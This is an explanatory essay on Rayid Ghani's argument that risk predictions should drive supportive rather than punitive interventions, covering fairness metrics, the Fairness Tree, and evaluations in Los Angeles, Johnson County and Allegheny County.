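# Rayid Ghani on using predictions to help people rather than punish them

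## What Ghani argues and where he has said it

Rayid Ghani is a professor of machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. He works with governments and charities on statistical models that estimate which people are at risk of harms such as jail or lead poisoning, so that someone can help them earlier. He was chief scientist of Barack Obama's 2012 election campaign, and Dremio's *Rayid Ghani*, a speaker biography, describes his job there as using data to influence voters, donors and volunteers. He then directed the Center for Data Science and Public Policy at the University of Chicago, and joined Carnegie Mellon's faculty in 2019, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Answers*. He also started Data Science for Social Good, a fellowship that trains computer scientists, statisticians and social scientists to work on problems like these.

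Ghani argues that a prediction about a person becomes good or bad only when someone acts on it. An estimate that a man will probably be back in jail within a year could lead to a visit from a police officer or from a mental health worker, and Ghani builds systems for the mental health worker.

Ghani combines three claims. The first is that the harm in a prediction depends on the action that follows. The second is that scarce help should go where the need is greatest. The third is that the people who build a system share responsibility for what others do with it. It helps to consider these claims separately, because a reader could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

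### Risk scores, errors and capacity

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a person is to have a given outcome. The model learns from old records what people with that outcome had in common, then scores new people by the same pattern.

Ghani gave a medical example in CXOTalk's *Data Science, AI, and Machine Learning*, a video interview. A hospital wants to find patients at risk of diabetes early enough to help them change how they live, and it has enough staff to reach 1,000 of them. The obvious approach is to rank everybody by risk score and start with the patients at highest risk.

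Some of those 1,000 patients would never have developed diabetes (false positives), and some patients who are not on the list will develop it (false negatives). To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the hospital has 10,000 patients, 1,500 of them will develop diabetes, and the model puts 600 of those on the list. Then 400 places go to people who did not need them, and 900 people who needed help get none. Even a flawless model would leave out 500 people who need help, because the hospital has only 1,000 places.

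Every model makes such mistakes, and Ghani worries about whom they affect. Black and brown patients in the United States go to hospital less and doctors underdiagnose them, so the old records understate how ill they are. A model trained on those records gives these patients low scores, the hospital passes them over, and the gap in diagnosis widens. The choice of which outcome to predict can do similar damage. Ghani described a health-care model whose designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs but had it predict spending, assuming that patients who cost more need more. Patients who were very ill but had never got proper care had cost little, so the model scored them as if they needed little.

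### The action decides the harm

Ghani put the argument most plainly in a talk at Subsurface, a conference for data engineers run by the software company Dremio. He asked the audience whether it is good or bad to build a system that predicts if somebody will commit a crime. Some people would call it bad, he said, because the system could be wrong and the police might arrest somebody because of it, while others would call it good for public safety. Ghani called it "neither good nor bad", because at that stage it is an analysis on a computer and nothing happens unless somebody acts on it. He said that arresting a person in advance because of the score is "pretty bad", but that finding out the person has mental health needs and providing services so that they stay out of jail is "really good".

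The published transcript of the talk has no date. Dremio held its first Subsurface in summer 2020, according to its *Open Source Innovations to be Unveiled at Subsurface LIVE Winter 2021* (2021), which does not name Ghani among the keynote speakers for the January 2021 edition. Summer 2021 is only a reasonable guess.

He had been working towards the point for some years. In 2017 he told GovInsider, a news site on public services, how a risk score might help a homeless shelter. Staff would learn that a person coming for a bed was also at risk of going to jail in the next year, and could make sure to spend time with them. He gave examples of help in that interview but no general rule about punishment.

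Ghani later gave a talk at Stanford, probably in 2018. He was still at Chicago, and a police project that had been awaiting launch at the time of the 2017 interview was now running. Stanford Medicine quoted him as saying, "Predictions by themselves aren't doing anybody any good." His point was slightly different from the one he made at Subsurface. He was complaining that researchers waste their work by putting their effort into the prediction and treating the intervention as "an afterthought", so nobody benefits.

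Ghani's clearest dated statement of the moral version is in *Equitable Algorithms* (2021), the record of a House Committee on Financial Services hearing held on 12 February 2020. Representative Sean Casten had asked whether regulators should look for bias in a model's outputs or in the way people use them. He could imagine one person using a crime forecast to prevent the crime and another using it to place a bet and make money. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, replied that it can't hurt to get the outputs right first. He added that in much of consumer lending the output is the decision, and no human looks at it afterwards who could catch a mistake.

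Ghani returned to Casten's question and called it probably the most critical one of the day. If a model predicts that somebody might commit a crime and the response is to arrest them, he said, "that is a punitive intervention", and wrongly flagging people is much worse than missing them. He said the reverse is true if the response is to send a mental health outreach team. "The intervention is what really decides how we design these algorithms," he told the committee. He and his colleagues have turned this reasoning into a decision guide called the Fairness Tree.

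Kearns's point limits Ghani's argument. When a bank's software refuses a loan with no person involved, the prediction and the action are a single event, and it hardly helps the applicant that the prediction was neutral in itself. Nearly all of Ghani's examples have a caseworker, a doctor or an inspector between the score and the person. He said at the same hearing that algorithms typically do not make critical decisions on their own, and shouldn't. That answers Kearns about what ought to happen, but it answers him less fully about the lending systems he was describing, which were already automatic.

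"Neither good nor bad" also conflicts somewhat with what Ghani told Congress. If a team should tune a model one way for arrests and another way for outreach, then the finished model already reflects a judgement about its use. Ghani (2023) made much the same point in his written testimony to the Senate, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, where he said that developers make hundreds of design choices, knowingly or not, and that those choices determine how the system behaves. The most defensible reading is probably that the idea of predicting crime is neutral, but any particular model built to do it is not.

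It is also not always obvious whether an action is supportive or punitive. Supportive interventions here are those meant to help the person flagged, and punitive ones are those that deprive that person of liberty, money or standing. Ghani has worked with police departments to predict which officers are at risk of misconduct, and the responses he has mentioned include counselling, training and desk duty. An officer might welcome the counselling but regard the desk duty as a punishment, even if both protect the public.

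People can also miss out on help when the prediction is fair. In the CXOTalk interview, Ghani imagined a mental health programme that does its outreach by phone, in English. "It doesn't matter how fair my machine learning model is," he said. The programme will still miss people who have no working number on file and people who don't speak English. Even if the model identified English and Spanish speakers in need equally well, English speakers would still get most of the help, and an audit of the model alone would not detect the problem. This is why he wants governments to measure what happens to people at the end of the process.

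### Who should get help when there is not enough

Most of the programmes Ghani works with can't reach everyone who needs them. At Subsurface, he asked his audience to imagine an organisation that can help 100 people a week and wants to make the best use of its resources. A system built for efficiency may pick the 100 people who are cheapest and easiest to help. A different system might reach only 20 people, but ones who might not have survived without help. Ghani presented this as a choice between efficiency and equity, and asked whether the engineers, the client or the people affected should make it.

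Ghani told the House Committee on Financial Services that anyone building a system that affects people's lives should design it explicitly to increase equity, because a system designed only for efficiency may leave behind people who are harder or more expensive to help. He also said the Los Angeles city attorney's office did the right thing when it chose the version of a model that did most to narrow racial gaps.

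This claim doesn't follow from the first. Someone could agree that arrest is a bad use of a risk score and outreach a good one, and still prefer to help the hundred. Ghani also says that equity involves tradeoffs. He told the committee that mostly random decisions will often be somewhat fair, but they won't get loans and services to the people who need them. He asked lawmakers whether society can accept what it would give up for a given kind of fairness.

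"Need" is also ambiguous here. It could refer to the people at highest risk, those who are hardest to help, or those whom the help would change most, and Ghani moves between these meanings. In the talk he said that Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to find the people who could "most benefit" from mental health outreach, and then described a model that predicts who will return to jail. The people at high risk and the people who would gain a lot from a visit may be largely the same or almost entirely different. He reported that the highest-risk people in Johnson County were benefiting most, which would make the two groups much the same there, but this may not be true of other programmes.

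Ghani answers the objection that public agencies shouldn't rank people by arguing that they already do. When places run short, somebody decides who gets one, whether by habit, by hunch or by who turns up first. He therefore wants predictive models compared with the existing process, and he told the Stanford audience that "today's system is also biased". Stanford Medicine reported that his group had checked its own models with a bias-auditing tool and that many fell short, but that all of the new systems were still less biased than the ones they replaced. These results are encouraging, but they come from a developer describing his own work.

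### What the builder owes

Ghani says that a prediction takes its character from what people do with it and from "what you allow others to do with it". The second part was addressed to the engineers in his audience. He said they tend to work in the middle of a project, after somebody has settled what the system is for and before somebody acts on the results, and that they can't be agnostic about either end. They should ask what the system will be used for, partly because the answer helps them build a better one, and speak up if something looks questionable. Often nobody has done anything sinister. A team optimises for accuracy because that is the standard thing to do, and when they ask who decided it, they find that nobody did. Ghani did not go into what an engineer should do if the client hears the concern and carries on.

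In his Senate testimony of 14 September 2023, Ghani objected that the choice of values too often falls to the developer by default, and wanted policymakers and the affected community involved as well. His main recommendation was that agencies buy AI for a specific use, with the intended outcome written down, and avoid general-purpose systems. His example was a system that matches unemployed people with training programmes, which an agency should judge by whether more people find work and whether existing gaps between groups persist. He argued that a system that does good in one setting can do harm in another, and that a narrow purpose helps prevent misuse.

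The written testimony never contrasts arrest with outreach, and this is the closest it comes. Buying for a specific use would make it harder for a police department to end up using a score meant for a housing programme, but it would not affect a score that the department bought openly for police purposes.

Ghani did not ask for a ban on punitive uses in that document, or when he spoke to the House in 2020. He asked the House to have existing regulators extend their rules to decisions made with AI and pay more attention to outcomes. At the Senate hearing he also backed a legal duty to tell people when AI has informed a decision about them, and said they need recourse, as when a bank must explain to a rejected applicant why it refused the loan (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, 2024). Recourse of that sort suits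 punitive decisions better than supportive ones, because people detained by the police know it and can object, while those overlooked by an outreach programme are not notified and may never learn that there was a list.

Child welfare would be a hard test of Ghani's argument, because a high score might lead to support for a family or to an investigation that ends with a child in care. He briefly mentioned his own work in the field to CXOTalk, alongside after-school programmes, as another area where failing to flag people from disadvantaged groups harms them. That is true if flagged families get help, but he did not say what happened to the families his models flagged.

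## How the action decides which errors are unfair

Ghani told Congress that the action determines which mistake is worse. If so, an agency has to count each type of error in each group, such as each racial group, and decide which type should be equal across groups, because it usually can't make them all equal.

### Counting the errors

Everyone a model scores ends up in one of four categories. True positives (TP) are people whom the model flags and who do meet the outcome. True negatives (TN) are people whom it doesn't flag and who don't meet it. The mistakes are the false positives (FP) and the false negatives (FN). Three measures combine these counts, shown here for a programme concerned with returns to jail:

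| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged people who do go back to jail |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of people going back to jail whom the model flagged |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of people staying out of jail whom the model flagged anyway |

Parity means that a measure, such as recall, is equal across groups. Exact equality is rare, so auditors usually allow a margin. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes a free auditing tool from Ghani's group that divides each group's figure by that of a reference group. The user decides how far the ratio may be from 1, and a common range is 0.8 to 1.25.

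The three measures are linked. If p is the share of a group that meets the outcome, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

where FPR is the false positive rate. This follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN meet the outcome and the model correctly flags recall × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones, which gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't meet the outcome gives the false positive rate.

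If two groups have the same precision and recall, the second and third factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates differ whenever p differs. The only useful exception is a model with no false positives, and nobody has such a model for human behaviour.

In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each. In group A, 400 people will go back to jail within a year, and in group B, 200 will. A programme flags 100 people in A and 50 in B.

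| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will return to jail | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged | 100 | 50 |
| True positives | 70 | 35 |
| False positives | 30 | 15 |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| Recall | 70/400 = 17.5% | 35/200 = 17.5% |
| False positive rate | 30/600 = 5% | 15/800 = 1.9% |

If the programme sends a mental health worker to everyone on the list, it is even-handed, because a person who is going to return to jail has the same chance of a visit in either group. But if the police detained everyone on the same list, they would lock up 5% of the people in group A who were going to stay out of trouble, and only 1.9% of such people in group B.

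Making the list fair for detention would also make it unfair for outreach. Suppose the programme keeps its 150 places and its 70% precision but equalises the false positive rate between the groups, at about 3.2%. It must then select about 64 people from A and 86 from B. Recall drops to 11% in A and rises to 30% in B, so the group with twice as many people in need gets fewer of the visits.

*Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems* (Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng, 2023), a set of workshop slides, illustrates the conflict with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS was twice as likely to wrongly label Black people as high risk, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly label white people as low risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that the score's precision was much the same for both races. Both findings could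 be correct because the share of people with a recorded new offence differed between the groups.

### The Fairness Tree

The Fairness Tree is a flow chart for choosing which measure to compare. In slides, Ghani describes it as joint work with Kit Rodolfa and Pedro Saleiro. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) reprints it as guidance on building the city's own models.

A team using the tree first decides whether it cares about who gets selected or about who is harmed by the model's mistakes. If it cares about selection, it checks whether the model picks equal numbers of people from each group, or numbers proportional to each group's size. If it cares about mistakes, it must then decide whether it trusts its records of who had the outcome.

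A team that does trust them then asks whether the action punishes or helps people. Punishment harms the people the model wrongly flags, so the team compares false positives across groups. If the action helps, the team compares false negatives instead, because the people harmed are those the programme misses.

The next step is to decide whose chances should be equal. The Amsterdam handbook illustrates this with bail. A team could calculate what share of the people a court refused bail were innocent, which amounts to comparing precision. Or it could calculate what share of the people who should have got bail the court refused, which is the false positive rate. Both measures are on the tree's punitive branch, so knowing that the action is punitive narrows the choice but doesn't settle the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica's measure covers people who should be free, while the company's covers people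 whom the score marks as high risk.

For supportive interventions, the tree separates programmes that can reach most people in need from those that can reach only a few. When places are scarce, it leads to comparing recall across groups. Recall is one minus the false negative rate, so if one is equal across groups the other is too, but gaps are easier to see in recall. If a programme reaches 10% of the people in need in one group and 20% in another, the recall figures make it clear that those in the first group are half as likely to be reached. The false negative rates, 90% and 80%, look fairly similar.

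Whether to trust the records probably deserves more attention than it gets. The Amsterdam handbook says readers can generally trust the labels in most datasets, which seems generous. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes, then compared its scores with records that also included blood tests. The model underestimated the risk in every group, and most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. An audit that relied on the doctors' diagnoses could find equal recall even if the model missed many more of the sick patients in those groups.

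### Who decides what counts as help

To use the tree, a team has to know whether its action helps or punishes. In 2023 Ghani, Rodolfa and Lingwei Cheng ran a workshop at a public policy conference on how to work this out (Cheng, Ghani and Rodolfa 2023, *Fairness Tree Workshop*). Participants played the different people with a stake in three cases: investigating reports of child maltreatment (whether this counts as help is disputed), allocating rental assistance, and choosing which tax returns to audit.

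Each of them filled in a table with four boxes, for people who do or don't need the intervention and who do or don't get it. For each box they marked whether the result was assistive or punitive from their character's point of view. The organisers' own example was diabetes screening:

| | Gets screening | Doesn't get screening |
|---|---|---|
| Needs it | Patient: help | Patient: harm |
| Doesn't need it | Patient: roughly neutral. Administrator: waste of money | Patient: neutral. Administrator: positive |

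For the patient, the worst outcome is needing screening and not getting it, so the patient's measure is the false negative rate. An administrator who thinks wasting resources is much worse than missing somebody would choose the false positive rate. They disagree about which mistake is worse, even though they agree about what the screening does.

The administrator's choice is a little odd, though, because someone worried about waste would want few false positives overall, whether or not the rate is equal across groups. Precision would also measure waste more directly, since it is the share of screenings that went to people who needed them. The table helps identify who is hurt by errors, but it is less useful for establishing that the person's concern is about fairness between groups.

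Ghani and colleagues intend the tree as a starting point for a conversation between technical experts, policymakers and the people affected, not as "the answer". They say the choice of measure depends heavily on context and on what those people value. Cheng and colleagues also hope the tree will help participants find the source of a disagreement, a more modest aim than resolving it. If the administrator and the patient still disagree after filling in the table, someone with authority has to choose.

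### Three designs in Los Angeles

The best-documented use of this reasoning is a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which had set up a unit to help people who kept returning to the courts for minor offences. *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (2020) explains that, because of heavy caseloads and badly linked records, prosecutors might not consider people's earlier cases when they returned, let alone offer them help beforehand. The team built a model to predict who would return, so the unit could prepare social services for them.

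The list had 150 places for each six-month period. The team gave the office three designs:

- **Efficiency** takes the 150 people with the highest risk scores, whatever their race. Precision was 72.7%.
- **Equality** makes recall the same in each racial or ethnic group. Precision was 70.7%.
- **Equity** gives higher recall to groups whose members return more often, in order to narrow the gap between groups. Precision was also 70.7%.

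A difference of two percentage points on a list of 150 is three people. About 109 people on the efficient list would have come back, compared with 106 on each of the other two.

In the earlier example of groups A and B, suppose that help keeps half of the people it reaches out of jail. With recall at 17.5% in both groups, the share returning falls from 40% to 36.5% in A and from 20% to 18.25% in B. Both groups are better off, but people in A are still twice as likely to go back. To lower that ratio, the programme has to go beyond equal recall and reach a larger share of the people in need in A than in B.

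This assumes that the help works equally well for everyone, which nobody could know from the predictions. It also means some people lose their places to others with lower scores. The office could have added places instead, but it would have needed about half as many again, for a total of 218 or 228 depending on the design.

The office chose the equity design, but this doesn't show that the programme worked. In 2020 the office was still setting up the system internally and exploring whether to deploy it, and it is unclear whether prosecutors later used it. The precision figures measure how well the model predicted returns to court, not whether the programme helped anyone avoid returning.

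### Was Los Angeles a lucky case?

Many researchers had assumed that fairer models would be noticeably less accurate, so a difference of three people was surprisingly small. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested whether the difference would be as small elsewhere. They used data from mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, California, and support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador. They also used a public dataset from DonorsChoose, a charity that raises money for classrooms, so others could repeat the analysis.

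Their method changes only the cut-off for each group, not the model. They rank the people in each group by risk score and calculate, for each person, what the group's recall would be if the list stopped there. Then they merge the groups in order of that recall and fill the places from the top. This gives every group roughly the same recall while the total number of places stays fixed. They chose the cut-offs on one set of records and tested them on later ones, as an agency would have to do.

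Before the adjustment, every programme had a large gap in recall between groups. In Johnson County, where the programme had 500 places, recall was between 40% and 100% higher for white people than for Black people, depending on the period. Choosing the fairest of the trained models would not have solved this, because every unadjusted model in the initial Johnson County test had a significant gap. After the adjustment, recall was close to equal, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point across the four programmes.

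Rodolfa and colleagues hypothesise that the change reduced accuracy so little because the programmes could reach only a few people. In such programmes, everyone near the cut-off has a fairly high risk, so swapping somebody just above it in one group for somebody just below it in another loses little accuracy. The researchers expect a larger loss in programmes with more places, and where the data predict the outcome much less well for one group than for another. They also tried picking a separate best model for each group, but the results were unreliable for Hispanic residents of Johnson County, a small group that made up about 11% of the people in the data.

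The study is good evidence that programs can equalize recall with little loss of accuracy when help is scarce. It tested only equal recall, so it doesn't show that the more ambitious equity design would lose little accuracy outside Los Angeles. Like the Los Angeles paper, it measured who would have been on the list, not what the help achieved.

San Jose also fits awkwardly in the group. Rodolfa and colleagues count its housing inspections as a supportive programme because inspectors protect tenants from dangerous housing. Two years earlier, Saleiro and colleagues, including Rodolfa and Ghani, had used housing inspections that lead to fines and repair bills as their example of a punitive intervention. Both descriptions are reasonable, since inspections make homes safer for tenants at the landlord's expense. But under the tree, tenants and landlords call for different measures, and Rodolfa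 and colleagues report only the one for tenants.

### When equal error rates make people worse off

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection to parity rules, arguing that making error rates equal can harm people in every group, including the groups the rules are supposed to protect.

Their main example is again diabetes screening. Screening has drawbacks, such as time off work, and one medical estimate is that patients tend to benefit from it if their risk of having diabetes is above 1.5%. The researchers built a model from national survey data on 18,000 people and applied that cut-off to everyone. Among patients with diabetes, it missed 1.7% of white patients and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients. Asian patients in the data tend to be at higher risk, so very few of those with diabetes fall below the cut-off.

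Lowering the cut-off to 0.9% for white patients and raising it to 2.5% for Asian patients would equalize their false negative rates at 0.7%. But patients in both groups would be worse off, because a white patient with a 1% risk would get a screening that probably isn't worth the trouble, and an Asian patient with a 2% risk would miss one that probably is.

This is a serious problem for one branch of the Fairness Tree. A team following the tree would compare false negative rates when a supportive programme can reach most people in need and the team cares most about those people. In this example, making equal rates a target would be a mistake, because a health service that can screen everyone who would benefit has no reason to turn some of them away. The service would do better to check that a 2% risk score means a 2% risk in every group and then use the same cut-off for all.

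The objection has less force when places are scarce, as they are in most of Ghani's projects, because some people who would benefit will miss out under any rule. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that the choice is then a real tradeoff. They imagine a city that spends $10,000 on rides to court so that fewer people go to jail for missing a hearing. Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money as efficiently as possible gets 730 more people to court, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Splitting the rides equally reduces that number to 710, a loss of just under 3%, which is much the same as in Los Angeles.

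These adjustments may also face a legal obstacle, since they set a different cut-off for each racial group. *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* discusses a dispute over whether that is lawful, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn that American courts hold explicit uses of race to a standard that is very hard to meet. An agency could therefore use the tree, choose equal recall, and then find that its lawyers won't allow the separate cut-offs that achieve it.

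Chohlas-Wood and colleagues would rather show people the tradeoff and ask what they prefer. They asked 144 Americans about the ride example and told them how many people would avoid jail under each option. The equal split was the most popular choice, and only 19% chose the most efficient option. The Los Angeles team similarly showed officials the precision of each design. But the survey respondents were members of the public rather than people with upcoming court dates, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whom to ask is itself difficult.

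## What happened when predictions were used to offer help

Ghani and his colleagues tested the effect of outreach in a randomised trial in Johnson County, Kansas. The outreach got more high-risk people into mental health care, but the trial left it unclear whether fewer of them went back to jail.

### The Johnson County model

Johnson County, in the suburbs of Kansas City, has about 600,000 residents. Some of them pass repeatedly through its jail, ambulances and mental health centre, and these services rarely shared records.

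Ghani's group built a first model for the county in 2016, when the county expected to contact 200 people a year. Salomon, Bauman and colleagues (2017) tested it on 2015 records in *Reducing Incarceration through Prioritized Interventions*. Of the 200 people with the highest risk scores, 102 went to jail that year, or 51%. Picking people who had one jail booking in the previous year would have been right 40% of the time, and a slightly more elaborate rule 42%. The 102 people spent an average of more than two months each in jail. The high-risk group had typically gone longer without contact with the mental health centre than other people in the data. This suggested that many had dropped out of care and that a call might bring them back.

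*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes the later model and the trial. Ghani and several county officials co-wrote it. The county linked records from its mental health centre, jail, ambulance service and health department, and from the police in its two largest cities. Staff matched people by details such as name, date of birth and social security number, then removed those details before giving the data to the researchers.

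The researchers developed the model on about 27,000 people who had left the jail in the previous three years. About 8,000 of them were eligible for outreach, which required living in the county and having some sign of a mental health need. The sign could be earlier contact with the centre, an answer to a jail questionnaire, or an ambulance crew's note about drug use or a psychiatric problem. The model predicted whether a person would return to jail within a year on a new arrest or a warrant. The researchers excluded returns to serve a sentence for an older case, which outreach could hardly prevent.

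By this time the county's mobile crisis team could contact 100 people a month. In the last test on old records, 82 of the 100 people with the highest risk scores returned to jail within a year. That was 12% better than ranking people by how many bookings they had in the previous year, which implies that the simpler ranking would have found about 73. The test seems to have covered all 27,000 people, not just the 8,000 eligible for outreach, so the lists the crisis team received may have been less accurate.

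### The field trial

The researchers suspected that a light programme might not be enough for people at the highest risk, and that people at moderate risk might benefit more from it. They therefore designed the trial to test whether outreach worked and at what level of risk it worked best.

They randomly assigned each eligible person once to either an outreach group or a control group. Every month from May 2019 to January 2020, they scored everyone again and drew 100 names from the outreach group, spread across three risk tiers. They drew a control list in the same way.

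| Risk tier | How the researchers picked names | Names a month | People in outreach group | People in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | At random from the 50 highest scores in each group | 40 | 276 | 232 |
| Medium | At random from the middle fifth of scores | 40 | 333 | 339 |
| Low | At random from the bottom two fifths | 20 | 175 | 168 |

That makes 1,523 people. The paper's text gives a total of 3,221, but its margins of error fit the smaller number.

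The crisis team didn't know which tier anyone was in. Its staff phoned first and then knocked on the door, until the pandemic made them send a letter instead. People in the control group could still get all the help the county already offered.

Rodolfa and colleagues don't report how many people the team reached. The county had no record of the outcome of many voicemails, letters and notices left on doors. The researchers compared everyone on the outreach lists with everyone on the control lists, whether or not contact took place. This is a sensible way to judge the programme, because the county pays for failed calls too. But when an effect is small, the comparison can't show whether the team failed to reach people or reached them but made little difference.

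These are the results for the high-risk tier over the following year, adjusted for age, sex and earlier jail and mental health records. The last column is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the county's mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | +3.9 to +17.7 |
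| Entered a county mental health programme | 10% | +4.5 points | −1.0 to +10.0 |
| Needed an ambulance | 17% | −2.9 points | −9.2 to +3.4 |
| Arrested in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | −13.3 to +1.3 |
| Returned to jail | 51% | −3.7 points | −12.5 to +5.1 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | −25.1 to +1.5 |

The only clear effect of the outreach was on the use of mental health services, which rose from 16% to about 27%. Raising that use was the aim, and the increase is large for a programme of calls and visits. The other results are all compatible with no effect, so the outreach may have prevented many returns to jail or none.

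Rodolfa and colleagues find it encouraging that arrests, returns to jail and days in jail all fell. This is somewhat encouraging, but the three measures shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence, because an arrest often leads to a booking and a booking to days in jail.

The pandemic made the trial harder to interpret because jail bookings in the county fell by about 40%, and part of every participant's follow-up year overlapped with that period. The estimated reduction in returns to jail was 5.4 points among people who joined before October 2019 and 1.7 points among those who joined later. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

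The trial also tested the model on new data. In the control group, 51% of high-risk people returned to jail, many more than in the other two tiers. This is below the 82% in the earlier test, but the trial drew on a narrower population. The researchers also removed people for a year after they had been on two lists, so later lists included lower-ranked people. The drop in bookings during the pandemic probably lowered the figure too.

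### Did the people at highest risk benefit most?

Rodolfa and colleagues conclude that outreach worked best for the people at highest risk. They had planned to compare risk tiers and had guessed that people at moderate risk would gain most, so they didn't go looking for this pattern after the fact.

The comparison between tiers is still weak. The paper gives detailed estimates only for the high-risk tier and describes the effects on arrests and jail in the other two as small and inconsistent. It reports no test of whether the effects differed between tiers. People in the lower tiers rarely went back to jail anyway, so outreach had less to prevent and a real effect would have been harder to detect.

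High-risk people may also have received more outreach, so extra calls could explain some of the apparent difference. The same person could be on two monthly lists, and this happened more often in the high-risk tier. If the researchers drew nine full lists, each high-risk person was on 1.3 of them on average, compared with 1.1 in the medium tier. Still, the increase in service use is some evidence against the fear that people at the highest risk were out of reach.

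Ghani had claimed as much in his Subsurface talk, before the paper came out, and also said the results were "actually reducing recidivism risk". The published estimates point in the same direction, but they don't establish either claim. He may have been describing early figures. The paper calls the results suggestive and promising, which is a fairer description.

### A jail screen without machine learning

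Johnson County already had a simpler programme. Since November 2016, jail staff have asked everyone they book eight questions, six about symptoms of severe mental illness and two about past psychiatric medication and hospital care. Answering yes to two of the symptom questions, or to either question about past care, flags a person for help. In March 2017, county staff started phoning flagged residents, usually within a day of their release, to connect them with a clinic or with a provider they had seen before. The outreach cost about $15 in staff time per person.

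Three economists at the University of Notre Dame, Batistich, Evans and Phillips (2021), studied the effect of the calls in *Reducing Re-arrests through Light Touch Mental Health Outreach*. People from neighbouring counties went through the same jail and answered the same questions, but weren't eligible for a call. Among 3,518 people whom the questions had flagged, the economists compared how the eligible and ineligible groups' return rates changed when the calls began.

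Staff tried to contact 95% of those eligible, spoke to about 45% and connected 27% with care. Returns to jail within 60 days fell by 7.8 percentage points more among residents than among non-residents, with a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 14 points. The difference after a year was 7.6 points, but its 95% range included zero.

This study wasn't randomised, and it had only four months of data before the calls began. During those months, residents returned to jail within 60 days about 7 percentage points more often than comparable non-residents, and the gap then disappeared. If residents happened to do unusually badly in those four months, some of the improvement would have come without any calls. But there was no similar drop among people the questions hadn't flagged.

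Some of the results look too large. Among people with no earlier mental health care, returns within 180 days fell by an estimated 34 points, although the programme connected only 16% of them with care. Batistich and colleagues advise caution about this estimate because the group was small.

The study later appeared in the *Journal of Urban Economics* as Batistich, Evans and Phillips (2025), *Reducing the burden of mental illness on the criminal justice system*. Results for America's *Brief Jail Mental Health Screen (BJMHS)* (2025), a catalogue entry for local governments, cites a 2025 study of the programme, probably this one. That study found a drop of 12 points at 180 days, compared with 9.9 in the 2021 draft. The entry gives a cost of about $278 per person, including medical care.

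### How much does the prediction add?

After a year, the estimated reduction in returns to jail was 7.6 points for the eight-question screen and 3.7 for the machine learning model. Both estimates are so uncertain that the difference could easily be chance, so the two studies don't show that the screen worked better.

The calls based on the screen had been running for two years when the trial began, and people in the control group could still get them. This also made the trial a harder test of the model, because it measured what the model's lists added in a county that was already contacting many people after jail.

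The two programmes probably had many people in common. More than 80% of the model's 100 highest-risk people had left jail within the previous 60 days, so most of them would recently have been offered the eight questions. But of the 100 people at highest risk in January 2019, only 10 had any contact with the mental health centre in the next month. The existing programmes weren't reaching most of the people the model identified, at least not quickly.

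Even so, using a model instead of a simple rule is likely to help only a little. The model's top 100 included about nine more people who would return to jail than the top 100 ranked by past bookings. If the trial's uncertain estimate is right, outreach prevented about 7% of returns. At that rate, choosing people with the model would prevent less than one extra return to jail for every 100 people contacted. Finding and contacting people before their next arrest probably matters much more than how the county ranks them.

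A trial could settle this by giving the same outreach to people chosen by the model, by the screen and by past bookings, but neither study did that.

The county has kept both approaches. Policy Research Associates, a firm that works on mental health and criminal justice, says the crisis team phones or visits people whom the county's data flag as likely to go to jail, and that a pilot uses the same approach for people at risk of overdose or suicide. According to the National Association of Counties' *Familiar Faces Initiative Case Study*, the team had eight mental health professionals and in 2022 worked with people for an average of 23 days while connecting them with other services. That is considerably more help than a phone call, so the trial's results may not carry over to it.

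### Rental assistance in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gives some tenants money for overdue rent to keep them in their homes. Tenants must ask for it, often by calling a helpline, and then join a waiting list that the county works through in order. Some are evicted before their turn comes. A team including Ghani tested whether the county could instead look at everyone facing eviction and offer help to those most likely to become homeless (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024, *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*).

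Their model predicts who will use a homelessness service, such as a shelter, within a year. The county can help about 100 people a month, so the researchers measured precision among the 100 people with the highest risk scores. The best models were at least 20% better on this measure than the best simple rule, which ranks tenants by how recently they used a homelessness service.

| Way of choosing 100 tenants | Average number who became homeless within a year |
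|---|---|
| Best models | 20 |
| Most recent use of a homelessness service | 15 |
| Longest wait since a court allowed the eviction (an approximation of the current queue) | 3 |
| At random | 2 |

As in Johnson County, a simple rule achieves most of the improvement. The rule finds about 12 more people than the queue, and the model finds about five more than the rule. To use the rule, the county would still have to link its eviction and homelessness records and contact tenants who haven't asked for help. Reaching those tenants matters because about 50 of the 75 people who became homeless in a typical group had never applied. The model would have found 28% of the people the current process missed, and the simple rule 23%.

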